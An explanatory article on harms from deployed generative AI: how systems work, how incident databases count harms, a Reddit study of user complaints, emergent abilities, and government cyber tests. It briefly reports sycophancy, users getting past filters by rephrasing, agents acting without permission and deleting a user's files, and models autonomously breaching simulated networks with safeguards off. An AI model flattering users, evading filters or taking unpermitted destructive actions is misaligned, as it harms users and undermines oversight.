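# Harms from generative AI systems in use: unexpected capabilities, misinformation, bias and deepfake fraud

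## What is a deployed generative AI system, and what counts as a harm from it?

A generative AI system is a product that creates text, images, audio or video, or takes actions, in response to a request. The best-known example is ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI launched in 2022. Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude work in much the same way, and other products make pictures, clone voices or write software. Each product is built around a model, the trained network that turns an input into an output. The company adds instructions, filters, search and links to other software. Deployment means making the whole system available to real users, and it includes every later update.

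It helps to distinguish an AI model from the system built around it, because people often blame "the AI" for a bad result when the fault lies in another part of the system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts with advisers from over 30 countries, makes this distinction (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). In its example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content processing, web access and connections to other applications. The same model can be used in many products and cause harm in only some of them.

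### How developers make a model

Developers first collect text, pictures and sound from across the internet and remove duplicates and some of the harmful material. They then use this data to pre-train the model. A text model receives the beginning of a passage and predicts the next fragment. The training program compares the prediction with the real text, then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside the network, to improve later predictions. The program repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. Bengio and colleagues say that pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

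The model learns during this process without anyone typing in facts or rules. Whatever it learns about chemistry, contract law or which jobs women do is spread across its weights in a form that even its developers cannot simply read, so they find out what it can do mainly by trying it.

Pre-training produces a "base model", which continues a passage fluently but is not much use as an assistant. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training. They train it further on examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and the training program rewards the kinds of answer they prefer. For mathematics and computer code, where a machine can check the result, the program can reward correctness directly. For most other questions, the reward depends only on people's preferences, and people do not always prefer the truest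 answer. This is one cause of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or good advice.

Recent gains in ability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power during use, which lets a model write out intermediate steps before it answers. A model's abilities therefore depend partly on what people do with it after pre-training. Elicitation means drawing out a model's abilities through prompts, tools, extra computing time or further training. An unexpected capability is an ability of a released model that its developer had not measured or foreseen.

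### One question, followed through a system

Suppose a 70-year-old woman asks a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood pressure tablets. Ibuprofen can make some of these medicines less effective and can harm the kidneys when combined with others.

In many products, an input filter, often a smaller model, screens her question for dangerous requests before it reaches the main model. Her question should pass, though a crude filter might block any mention of drugs. Filters also miss some harmful requests. According to Bengio and colleagues, users can still sometimes obtain harmful material by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps.

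The system then adds her words to a set of standing instructions, the "system prompt", which she normally doesn't see. The company that runs the product writes these instructions, and it may not be the company that trained the model. For example, a pharmacy chain could build a customer-service chatbot on a model it rents from a developer. If the chain instructs the chatbot to answer in two sentences, the answer may leave out a warning she needs, and testing the model without those instructions would not have revealed the problem.

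The system may also add her earlier messages, or notes it has stored about her. These can reveal her age, her sex or where her family comes from. Age can be a sound medical reason to change the advice, but a surname is not. If people with certain surnames regularly got vaguer or worse answers, that would be bias, meaning a systematic difference in how a system describes or treats people that depends on group membership and not on relevant facts. One odd answer would not establish bias, which shows up only when someone compares many answers.

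Next the system may search web pages or a company's own database and paste what it finds into the model's input. This supplies facts newer than the training data, and a good source makes a good answer more likely. But the model also receives any errors in those sources, which might include an outdated leaflet, a confident but mistaken forum post, or text that somebody planted to mislead chatbots.

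The model then produces the answer fragment by fragment. Most systems choose each fragment partly at random, so two people who ask the same question can get different replies. At this stage the model may produce a hallucination, a fluent statement presented as fact that is false or has no source. It might state that a daily dose is safe when no guideline lists it, or cite a study that does not exist. If the woman adds that her neighbour takes both and feels fine, sycophancy may make the reply more reassuring.

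An output filter may check the reply before she sees it, but such filters screen mainly for harmful subject matter and can miss a wrong dose in a courteous paragraph. After that, only the woman herself can catch the error, and Bengio and colleagues point to "automation bias", people's tendency to rely on automated systems without enough scrutiny.

With a chatbot, nothing more happens until she acts. An agent takes actions itself, such as browsing or running code, over many steps with little human direction. If she had told an agent to sort out her medicines for the month, it might have ordered the ibuprofen because of the same error, which she would never have read.

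How quickly a fault can be fixed also depends on where it lies. A company can rewrite its standing instructions in an afternoon, but retraining a model takes much longer. If the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters, the developer may have no way to fix the fault. It cannot recall the copies, and anyone who has one can run it without the filters and remove much of the safety training.

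### What counts as a harm

A wrong answer is not yet a harm. If the woman follows it and falls ill, the event can be recorded as an incident, meaning that an AI system caused or contributed to harm. If her pharmacist catches the mistake in time, the event is a hazard, meaning that it could have caused harm. Hazards are worth recording for the same reason that airlines record near misses, but counting them together with incidents overstates the harm done.

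Under that definition, a system can have "contributed to" a harm without being its only cause. When a criminal uses a cloned voice to talk an employee into a bank transfer, the causes include the voice tool, the criminal, the company's payment rules and the bank. This kind of fraud also existed long before the tool did. Bengio and colleagues use the term "marginal risk" for the risk a model adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. Marginal risk is the right quantity to ask about, but it is much harder to measure than the number of cases in which AI played some part.

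### Misuse, malfunction and the effects of mass use

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Misuse, the shorter word for malicious use, is harm that a person intends and uses the system for. Malfunction is harm from a system that fails or acts as nobody intended. Systemic risks come from widespread use across a society, and they can arise even when every single output is acceptable. The survey's two examples are effects on the labour market and on people's ability to make their own choices. It notes that tens of millions of people use AI "companion" apps and that a small share of them show signs of increased loneliness, though as Inside Privacy, a blog from the law firm Covington, says in its summary, other studies find the opposite or no measurable effect. (The European Union's AI Act also speaks of "systemic risk", but there the term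 means risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most powerful models.)

Deepfake fraud is clearly misuse. A deepfake is AI-generated or AI-altered audio, images or video in which a real person appears to say or do something they did not. Some writers, including Bengio and colleagues, also use the word for invented events, which leads to higher counts of deepfakes. Criminals often combine deepfakes with phishing, which uses deceptive messages to get targets to hand over money, passwords or access. Spear phishing is phishing tailored to one person, and it used to require some research and competent writing.

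Misinformation falls into more than one category. The word covers false content whatever the intent, so it includes the chatbot's invented dose, which is a malfunction. It also includes disinformation, which is false content that somebody spreads on purpose, and making that with a chatbot is misuse. Each can contribute to the other, as when a propagandist publishes a false story and a chatbot finds it through a search tool, then repeats it to a user who asked in good faith. Misinformation may also have a mass effect if much of the public comes to rely on a few systems that make the same mistakes.

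Bias belongs mostly under malfunction, since few developers want a system that treats people unequally. This classification is not from the 2026 survey, which covers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities and drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, all of which the 2025 edition covered. The omission of bias reflects a division of labour, not a finding that the problem had gone away. Mass use also adds to the harm, because a model that many firms use to sort applications can reject the same person at all of them, while one prejudiced recruiter affects only one firm's applicants.

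Unlike misinformation, bias and deepfake fraud, an unexpected capability is not in itself a harm. It can lead to harm through misuse, when a criminal finds a use for it, or through malfunction, when an agent uses a skill that nobody had thought to restrict. Some unexpected capabilities never do damage, and a fair number are welcome.

The categories matter chiefly because the remedies differ. A company can counter misuse by refusing requests, watching accounts and helping the police, but the people misusing the system adapt. Better engineering can reduce malfunctions, which don't involve an adversary. There may be no faulty product to fix when the harm comes from mass use. The categories overlap when, for example, a filter fails to stop a fraudster, because that malfunction allows misuse.

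### Checks before release

Pre-deployment vetting is the set of checks made before a system's release that can delay, change or stop that release. Developers do most of it themselves. They run standard sets of test questions, measure dangerous abilities and carry out red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make the system produce harmful output. Some also give early access to outside evaluators, such as the research organisation Apollo Research, and to government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Vetting sometimes changes a release. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks that year, though most such measures remained voluntary and only a few jurisdictions had begun to turn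 some of them into law. They also report that results from tests before release do not reliably predict a system's usefulness or risk in real use, a problem they call the evaluation gap.

### How many people use these systems

In February 2026 OpenAI counted a little over 900 million weekly users of ChatGPT. By 31 July it had more than 1 billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), and on 29 September OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gave a figure of 1.2 billion a week. The total was still about 1.2 billion in early December, according to Faisal's *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (2026). More than 100 million of those accounts are now paid, and OpenAI has begun to offer paying users around the world an always-on agent called Dots. All these figures are OpenAI's own counts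 and exclude other companies' systems.

Estimates for the wider market are older and rougher. In October 2025, DataReportal's *Digital 2026* estimated that well over 1 billion people, and possibly close to 1.5 billion, used standalone AI tools each month. Google's AI search summaries were reaching more than 2 billion people a month, many of whom had simply typed a search and found a model's answer above the links. Use also varies widely by country. Bengio and colleagues found that over half the population uses AI in some countries, while the share was probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

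People increasingly use ChatGPT to find information. Tech Digest reported on a working paper by OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard, who analysed 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations. In July 2025, 24% of conversations were requests for information, up from 14% a year earlier. By November 2026, OpenAI put ChatGPT's search-like queries at about a fifth of Google's volume. That comparison needs some caution, because Southern (2026) notes in *Google's Search Volume Is About 5x ChatGPT's, OpenAI Says* that the company counts each question that sends ChatGPT to the web, and that traffic data gives a different picture. OpenAI has also not explained how it compared the two figures, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*.

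At this scale, even a rare fault can affect many people. Suppose a serious error occurs once in every 100,000 conversations, and each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users has just one conversation a week. About 12,000 people would encounter the error every week. A developer who tested 10,000 similar conversations before release would have had about a 90% chance of never seeing it.

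## How much harm has been recorded, and how far can the counts be trusted?

The usual figures for harm from AI come from three public collections: the AI Incident Database, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development), and the AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They cover all kinds of AI, so they include robotaxi crashes and false facial-recognition matches as well as chatbot errors. All three rely mainly on news reports. If the woman who asked about ibuprofen fell ill, her case would probably not appear in any of them unless someone connected the illness to the chatbot and a journalist wrote about it.

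### From news report to database entry

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, and its editors also search the news. The editors check each submission against a minimum level of AI involvement, according to Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026*. They then combine all reports about one event into a single numbered entry (Booth, *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, 2026). An entry needs only an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. The total therefore includes hazards as well as incidents, and many entry titles contain the words "reportedly" or "allegedly".

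The OECD has automated nearly the whole process. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* sets out the steps:

1. Event Registry, a news-tracking service, processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". About 1,000 events a day have tags that relate to AI.
2. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, discards events that look irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, using a summary of each.
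3. The models classify the individual articles in the same way, and the most common label wins. If two of an event's three articles describe a hazard, the event becomes a hazard.
4. Another model, o3-mini, uses the top three articles to write a title and summary and to fill in details such as the type and severity of harm.
5. The system finds the ten existing entries most similar to the new one, and o3-mini decides whether any of them belongs with it.

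The merging works less well for long-running stories. The system adds articles to an event for four days, and the OECD expects that later articles will often become separate entries. A harm that returns to the news with a lawsuit and then a verdict could therefore count three times. The OECD also does not independently check the news stories.

MIT's tracker takes all its reports from the AI Incident Database and uses a language model to classify them by cause, type of harm, severity and other features. The researchers say the model agrees with a consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, but they still describe the patterns as indicative. Because the tracker and the database use the same reports, a trend that appears in both is supported by only one source of evidence.

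### The totals

The news site Cybernews found 346 cases for 2025 in the AI Incident Database, TechRound reported. Stanford HAI gives 362, up from 233 in 2024. Both figures can be right because editors keep adding older cases. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that this changes the totals for past years.

Cybernews found deepfakes in 179 of its 346 cases, or just over half. It classed 37 cases as violent or unsafe content and 132 as fraud, 107 of which used deepfakes. ChatGPT was named most often, in 35 cases, followed by Grok, Claude and Gemini with 11 each. These counts are weak evidence of which product is most dangerous, because ChatGPT has an enormous number of users and most of the reports named no tool. A scam victim usually knows which social network showed the fake video but not which software made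 it.

Additions have continued at a similar pace. Atherton (2026), an editor at the database, lists 108 new entries for November 2025 to January 2026 in *AI Incident Roundup*. Atherton counted another 109 from February to April, and the batch for May to July had 148. Not all of the 365 entries added in these nine months describe events from that period. One in the first batch concerns deepfake videos from an Indian election campaign in 2020. Scams were the largest group in both later batches, with 22 and 27 entries.

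The OECD's figures are higher. Its monitor counted 92 reported incidents a month in 2022 and 324 a month in 2025, and Stanford HAI reports a peak of 435 in January 2026. A change of method partly affects the comparison with 2022, since the OECD introduced its language-model process only in November 2024 and has been reclassifying older events since. By November 2026, *AIM*, the monitor's live page, listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards.

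MIT finds that people caused about half of the incidents intentionally, so misuse and malfunction each account for a large part of the record. The most common purpose of the AI systems involved was making deepfake videos. MIT also places only 2% of incidents before deployment. This figure measures when the harm happened, not how many of the problems testing could have caught. It is low because a system that nobody outside the company has used can rarely harm anyone or make the news.

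Using MIT's classifications, Booth found that reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025, while reports of harm from people's interactions with AI rose, including cases where chatbots encouraged delusions. Reports of malicious use have grown the most, to eight times their 2022 level. The fall in misinformation reports does not show that false content declined overall, because the classification counts deliberate disinformation as malicious use. Fewer news stories about discrimination could mean that systems treat people more equally, or that journalists have moved on to chatbots and deepfakes.

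### What counts as one incident?

The collections define incidents differently. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions, which differ mainly on whether to count events that could have caused harm but did not. The AI Incident Database includes near harms, and the AIAAIC Repository, another public collection, includes events that "potentially" cause harm. The OECD classes such events as hazards, not incidents. Laws use narrower terms. The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by its results, such as a death or serious damage to property. California's law on frontier AI also covers some cases in which a model deceives its own developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe, even if nobody is hurt.

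The OECD's definition of a hazard is especially broad, covering anything that could plausibly lead to harm. Of the ten entries dated 10 November 2026 on the OECD's live page, four were hazards. One was a forecast that AI would eliminate 800,000 German jobs over 15 years, and another was Microsoft's lobbying against a proposed American ban on Chinese data-centre parts. Policymakers have reason to follow such things, but they are very different from the near misses that airlines record. The monitor's total includes these hazards, so it is not a count of harms. The six incidents that day were also varied, and included shopping scams with AI-generated influencers and 850 job cuts at the airline Qantas, which the monitor attributed partly to AI.

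There is also no agreed way to count repetition. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a failure that recurs is one incident or many, and how to count harm that one model does to many people. The answer can greatly change a total. In Atherton's list, an investment fraud that took 500 million kronor from 5,000 Swedes is one entry, and so is the case of a playschool owner in India who lost about $1,080 to a caller with a cloned voice. Another entry covers all the sexualised images of real people that the chatbot Grok posted on the social network X. Booth cites an estimate that Grok was producing 6,700 such images an hour.

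### What the counts leave out

The count of incidents depends heavily on what journalists choose to cover and what editors search for. Atherton told Booth that greater media scrutiny explains part of the rise. His own editing also affected the count. After seeing reports of manipulated videos around Kosovo's election, he searched the country's local news for earlier cases. As a result, 14 of the 25 political incidents in the May to July batch concern Kosovo, a country of under 2 million people. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of frequency. Presumably many other countries would produce a similar cluster if somebody searched their local news as carefully.

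That search was meant to correct a known bias in the database, whose coverage Stanford HAI describes as skewed towards English-language media and prominent incidents. The OECD's monitor works in many languages, which helps with the language skew, but it still draws only on news outlets.

Private harms mostly stay out of both. Few people tell a reporter that they followed bad medical advice or lost money to a fake relative, and someone turned down by a biased system may never find out. Companies hold far better records of what their systems do, but these also have gaps. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. New laws in the EU and California require developers to report only the most serious cases.

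Even a complete count of harms would not measure how risky each use is, because it doesn't account for how much people use the systems. Suppose people have 1 billion conversations with chatbots in a year, one in every million does serious harm, and journalists report a tenth of the harmful ones. That makes 1,000 harms and 100 recorded incidents. Three years later, people have 6 billion conversations a year, and developers have cut the rate of harm to one in 2 million. There are now 3,000 harms and, if journalists still report a tenth of them, 300 recorded incidents. Recorded incidents have tripled, although each conversation is half as likely to do serious harm.

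The increase in this example is real, since three times as many people are harmed, but it doesn't show that the systems have become less safe. A change in press coverage could produce the same figures with no increase in harm. If journalists had reported three in ten of the original 1,000 harms instead of one in ten, the database would also have 300 incidents.

Any of these explanations could apply to the actual rise in the OECD's count, which was about 3.5-fold between 2022 and 2025. Chatbot use has grown by much more than that, because ChatGPT did not appear until the end of 2022. But no public source gives the number of uses for all the AI systems in the monitor, so nobody can calculate a rate per use.

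The OECD makes one useful adjustment by comparing incidents with all AI news. In a conference talk in January 2026, the OECD (2026) described this share as stable while the absolute number rose. On its live page, it now says the share has gone down. This is good evidence that growing press interest in AI accounts for much of the increase in the count. It is weaker evidence about safety, because AI news also includes stock prices, product launches and elections, and more coverage of any of these would lower the share without preventing any harm. The OECD has also grouped the monitor's reports into 14 themes, but its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) again compares how much coverage each theme gets.

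The counts are most useful as evidence that a kind of harm exists and recurs. For example, hundreds of separate reports from many countries leave little doubt that deepfake scams happen repeatedly. The counts are poor evidence of how common a harm is, and even poorer evidence of whether AI is becoming safer.

### What people complain about themselves

Studying what users write avoids relying on press reports. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), from Google and the University of Edinburgh, did this with Reddit, a large discussion site, in *Move Fast and Mend Things*. They chose the 1,000 forums with the highest proportions of posts about AI harms and collected 5.7 million posts from January 2025 to June 2026. A Gemini model picked out about 575,000 that seemed to describe a harm from AI. It then derived 12 categories from the posts and assigned each post to one or more of them.

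Frustration with a product was the largest category, at 45% of posts, followed by hallucinations and other inaccuracies (16%) and psychological distress (14%). The table compares some of the results with the AI Incident Database's batch for May to July 2026, though the two sets of categories match only roughly.

| Kind of harm | Database entries (of 148) | Reddit posts (of 575,000) |
|---|---|---|
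| Scams, fraud and impersonation | 27 (18%) | 16,076 (2.8%) |
| Political manipulation and disinformation | 25 (17%) | 2,087 (0.4%) |
| False or inaccurate output | 19 (13%), in legal and other formal documents | 94,005 (16%) |
| Self-harm and severe mental health crises | 11 (7%), including violence and other chatbot harms | 5,393 (0.9%) |
| Frustration with a product | no such category | 259,820 (45%) |

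Part of the difference arises because the database records an event once, however many news reports cover it, while every Reddit post about the same fault is counted separately. Reddit posts can also describe harms too minor to make the news. A court case invented by a chatbot becomes news when a lawyer files it and a judge objects, but a programmer may post on Reddit after losing an afternoon to an invented function.

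Reddit's users are also disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, while many victims of investment fraud are older. Over 70% of the posts concern harm to the person posting, but some fraud victims have not yet realised that the famous person in the video was fake. Few people would post about political disinformation as their own experience, because it does not usually happen to one identifiable person.

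The category names can also be misleading. Only 28,238 of the 94,005 posts classed as hallucinations and inaccuracies describe factual hallucinations. Another 32,427 complain that a system ignored instructions, and most of the rest concern faulty code or arithmetic. Half of the posts classed as distress express anxiety about AI in general, including its effect on jobs, rather than harm from using a particular product.

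Rowe and colleagues tested the filter on 100 posts, 50 it had accepted and 50 it had rejected. Fifteen of the accepted posts were not about an AI harm. If that rate held throughout, about 400,000 of all the accepted posts would be relevant. The filter wrongly rejected only one post in the test, but it rejected roughly nine in ten of all the posts it screened, so it could have missed many thousands of relevant ones. The percentages are best read as a rough ranking of what these users complain about.

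Reddit's main advantage is speed, because the researchers could see the effects of a change to a chatbot within days. Posts from people grieving for a chatbot's old personality surged in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, and again in February 2026, when it withdrew that model permanently. Complaints about agents that acted without permission also rose steeply in early 2026, including one from a user who came back to find that an agent had deleted their entire home directory.

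Both sources reveal little about harms that victims cannot see, and bias is the clearest example. The Reddit study has 70,157 posts under bias and unfairness, but most concern gig workers' pay and conditions or the recommendations people see online. Only about 11,000 assignments fall under demographic discrimination or automated hiring. One applicant described spending nearly an hour recording interview answers and being rejected within five minutes. The applicant had good reason to suspect that a machine had made the decision, but could not know whether it would have treated someone else differently.

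## Why do released models turn out to have abilities their developers did not foresee?

Developers could prevent more of the harms recorded in incident databases if they knew everything a model could do before they released it, but nobody has ever had a complete list of a large model's abilities. This is partly because of how training works and partly because of what people do with a model afterwards.

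### Skills that nobody designed

Pre-training has one general objective, to predict the next fragment of text better, and almost any skill can help with that. A model that can add will better predict the text after "247 + 385 =". A model that links red soil and a certain style of road marking with a particular country will predict travel writing better. Developers can watch the average prediction error fall during training, but they cannot tell from that average which skills produced the improvement.

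Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that users prompt models to do tasks that pre-training does not explicitly include, and that researchers probably do not know the full range of tasks a model can perform.

Some of these abilities are dangerous. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the UK's AI Security Institute sees the ability to carry out cyberattacks increasingly emerging as a by-product of general gains in programming and autonomy, without explicit training. This is plausible, since the skills needed to find and repair a flaw also help in exploiting one. Developers therefore can't keep a coding model harmless just by not training it to attack.

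Developers also cannot safely infer one ability from another. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues described AI abilities as "jagged" because leading systems had reached gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad questions but still struggled to count objects in an image. Newer models may no longer have that weakness, but someone still has to think of a separate test for each ability.

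The location-guessing craze of April 2025 shows how a developer can miss an obvious ability. Users of OpenAI's new o3 model gave it ordinary photographs and asked where they were taken, and PetaPixel's *ChatGPT Is Scary Good at Guessing the Location of a Photo* (2025) described the results as slightly unnerving. *Watching o3 guess a photo’s location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining* (Willison, 2025) recommended using photos without obvious landmarks. Willison, a programmer, also had to switch off ChatGPT's memory to stop it taking hints from his earlier conversations. Two days later, he reported that a strong player of GeoGuessr, a game of guessing locations from pictures, had narrowly lost to o3 over five rounds. The player had also planted false coordinates in the image files. For a photo of an Andean coffee farm, o3 identified that the coordinates pointed to suburban Bangkok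 and disregarded them.

Five rounds are too few to rank o3 against human players, and the model sometimes failed badly. The ability was also not entirely new. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT is now a potent tool for finding the locations of photos* cites tests by the news site TechCrunch in which GPT-4o, an older model, gave the same correct answer as o3 more often than not. OpenAI may have started the craze, which Manual do Usuário's *ChatGPT can guess the location of photos* traces to an example in the company's launch announcement. Yet OpenAI's safety report for o3 did not specifically address location-guessing, according to the TechCrunch story in All Global News' *Reverse Location Search with ChatGPT*. OpenAI seems to have known about the skill but overlooked that a stalker could use it to work out where a stranger lives or drinks coffee from a casual snapshot.

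### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Developers seem unable to predict some abilities by testing small models and extending the trend, because these abilities do not improve steadily as models get larger. In 2022 Wei and colleagues collected dozens of such cases, and called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a set of arithmetic problems with numbers of up to three digits, for example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion weights, and then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models did the same at 68 billion.

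One example is a test called Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion weights, did no better than chance when it was shown a single example first. Its developers suggested that the model's design might be the cause. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion weights, later did clearly better than chance without the design changes they had proposed, so GPT-3's problem had been its size.

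Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from the scoring. Suppose a task has *L* steps, a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and a mistake in one step does not affect the others. The model then gets the whole task right with probability *p*^*L*. For ten steps, raising *p* from 0.80 to 0.95 raises this probability from about 11% to about 60%. The average number of wrong steps, *L*(1 − *p*), falls linearly as *p* rises, in this case from 2 to 0.5.

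| Accuracy per step | Average wrong steps out of 10 | Chance that all 10 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

A small test makes the effect worse. A researcher who tests the model in the top row on 100 ten-step problems has about a 90% chance of seeing it solve none of them, and could easily conclude that it lacks the ability.

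Schaeffer and colleagues checked this account on GPT-3 models of four sizes, using multiplication and addition problems. On longer answers, performance jumped at larger sizes when they gave credit only for a fully correct answer, but it improved smoothly when they scored the same answers by the number of wrong digits. They also ran many more test problems and found that even the smallest model did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. Schaeffer and colleagues also created an apparently sudden ability in image-recognition networks by counting a success only when the network classified several images correctly in a row.

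Their reply undermines the idea that a sudden rise in scores reflects a sudden change inside the model. It also gives forecasters a useful measure to track while full success is still near zero, which is accuracy per step. But the rise in full success is still real. A user who wants a working program or a correct tax return has little use for one with two mistakes in it, so a model that succeeds 60% of the time is much more useful to them than one that succeeds 11% of the time. The same is true for a criminal whose scheme fails if any step fails.

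The formula is also a simplification because, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, errors are not really independent, and an agent that notices its own mistakes can recover from some of them. They claimed only that some of the reported emergent abilities were products of the analysis, not that models never have such abilities.

Later work suggests that some jumps still appear under better scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compares models by their average prediction error in pre-training instead of by size. On two exam-style tests, performance starts to improve only once that error falls below a threshold, even with the kind of continuous scoring that Schaeffer and colleagues recommended. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes on continuous measures, in models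 far smaller than those in the original dispute. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested. The dispute is partly about definition. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) raises the question of whether an ability that looks sudden under one measure and gradual under another should count as emergent. A developer deciding on a release does not have to settle that question, but it matters whether anyone measured the ability finely enough to foresee it.

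### Getting more out of the same model

Even a perfect measurement of a model's abilities on release day would go out of date, because people keep finding better ways to use the model. OpenAI described GPT-3 in 2020. A 2022 paper listed by Wei and colleagues found that the model could reason through problems step by step if the prompt told it to, without worked examples. This improvement did not require training a new model.

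*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) gives an early systematic estimate of how much such techniques add. It expresses each gain as the extra training that would be needed to match it. If a model with a calculator scores as well as a model without one that took five times as much computing power to train, the calculator has a "compute-equivalent gain" of 5. Most of the techniques examined had a gain above 5, and some exceeded 20.

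Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights, learned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 on tests of facts and mathematics, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing power to train. Teaching Toolformer to use the tools took about 0.1% of the original training effort. Step-by-step prompting needed no extra training. On many tests, it improved results as much as using at least nine times the computing power in training would have, but it required about ten times as much computing per answer.

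These figures are rough, and Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate. They ran no experiments of their own and relied on published results, often from the papers that introduced the techniques. Researchers presenting a new technique have a strong incentive to pick tests on which it works well. Most gains were also limited to certain tasks, as with a calculator, which helps with arithmetic but not translation.

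More recent measurements show that the effect can be very large. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, all of which people can solve. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's score varied with its "reasoning effort" setting, which controls how much it works through before it acts, and with the harness, the software that connects it to the games. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. With a second harness, which carried over the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condensed long histories, it scored 98.0% at low effort and 99.9% at high effort.

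The higher score did not come mainly from more computing, because the 99.9% run cost about $19,000 and the 62.7% run cost about $26,000. More reasoning effort did not consistently raise the score either. With the standard harness, the model scored 35.2% with reasoning turned off, twice its score at low effort. An evaluator who tried only the standard harness at low effort would have reported that GPT-6 Astra failed most of the test, even though changing the software was enough for the model to pass almost all of it.

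A model can gain abilities through further training while keeping the same name. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version of Mythos succeeded in 6 of 10, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With so few attempts, luck could explain much of the difference, but the later version also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which no earlier model had done. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, accuracy per step would only have to rise from about 96.3% to 98.4% to raise the success rate from 30% to 60%.

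The developer does not control all of these improvements. Davidson and colleagues put the computing cost of training GPT-4 at around $50 million, which few organisations can afford. Some of the additional training they studied cost less than 0.01% as much as the original training, or under $5,000 for a model like GPT-4. Outsiders can try such training on open-weight models and new prompts on any chatbot they can access.

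### The December 2026 cyber test

After Mythos finished The Last Ones, the AI Security Institute spent five months building a harder test called Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December 2026 the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that OpenAI's two newest Astra models had broken into it in every completed run, without human help. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the counts as 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The median cost fell from $429 for GPT-6 Astra to $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and the median time fell from 42.6 hours to 15.4 hours. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

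The test conditions favoured the models. The testers had switched off the safeguards against cyberattacks, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026). The result therefore shows what the model can do if someone gets past its safeguards, but not that a member of the public could use ChatGPT to break into a well-defended company.

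The jump from no successes to all successes also exaggerates how abruptly the underlying skill grew. All the runs used the same network, so one obstacle that GPT-5.6 Sol could not pass would have stopped it every time. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular tested both models on many separate challenges and found large but partial gains. The success rate rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". This is roughly the pattern that Schaeffer and colleagues would expect, with a steep rise on one long all-or-nothing task and a more moderate rise in an average over many tasks.

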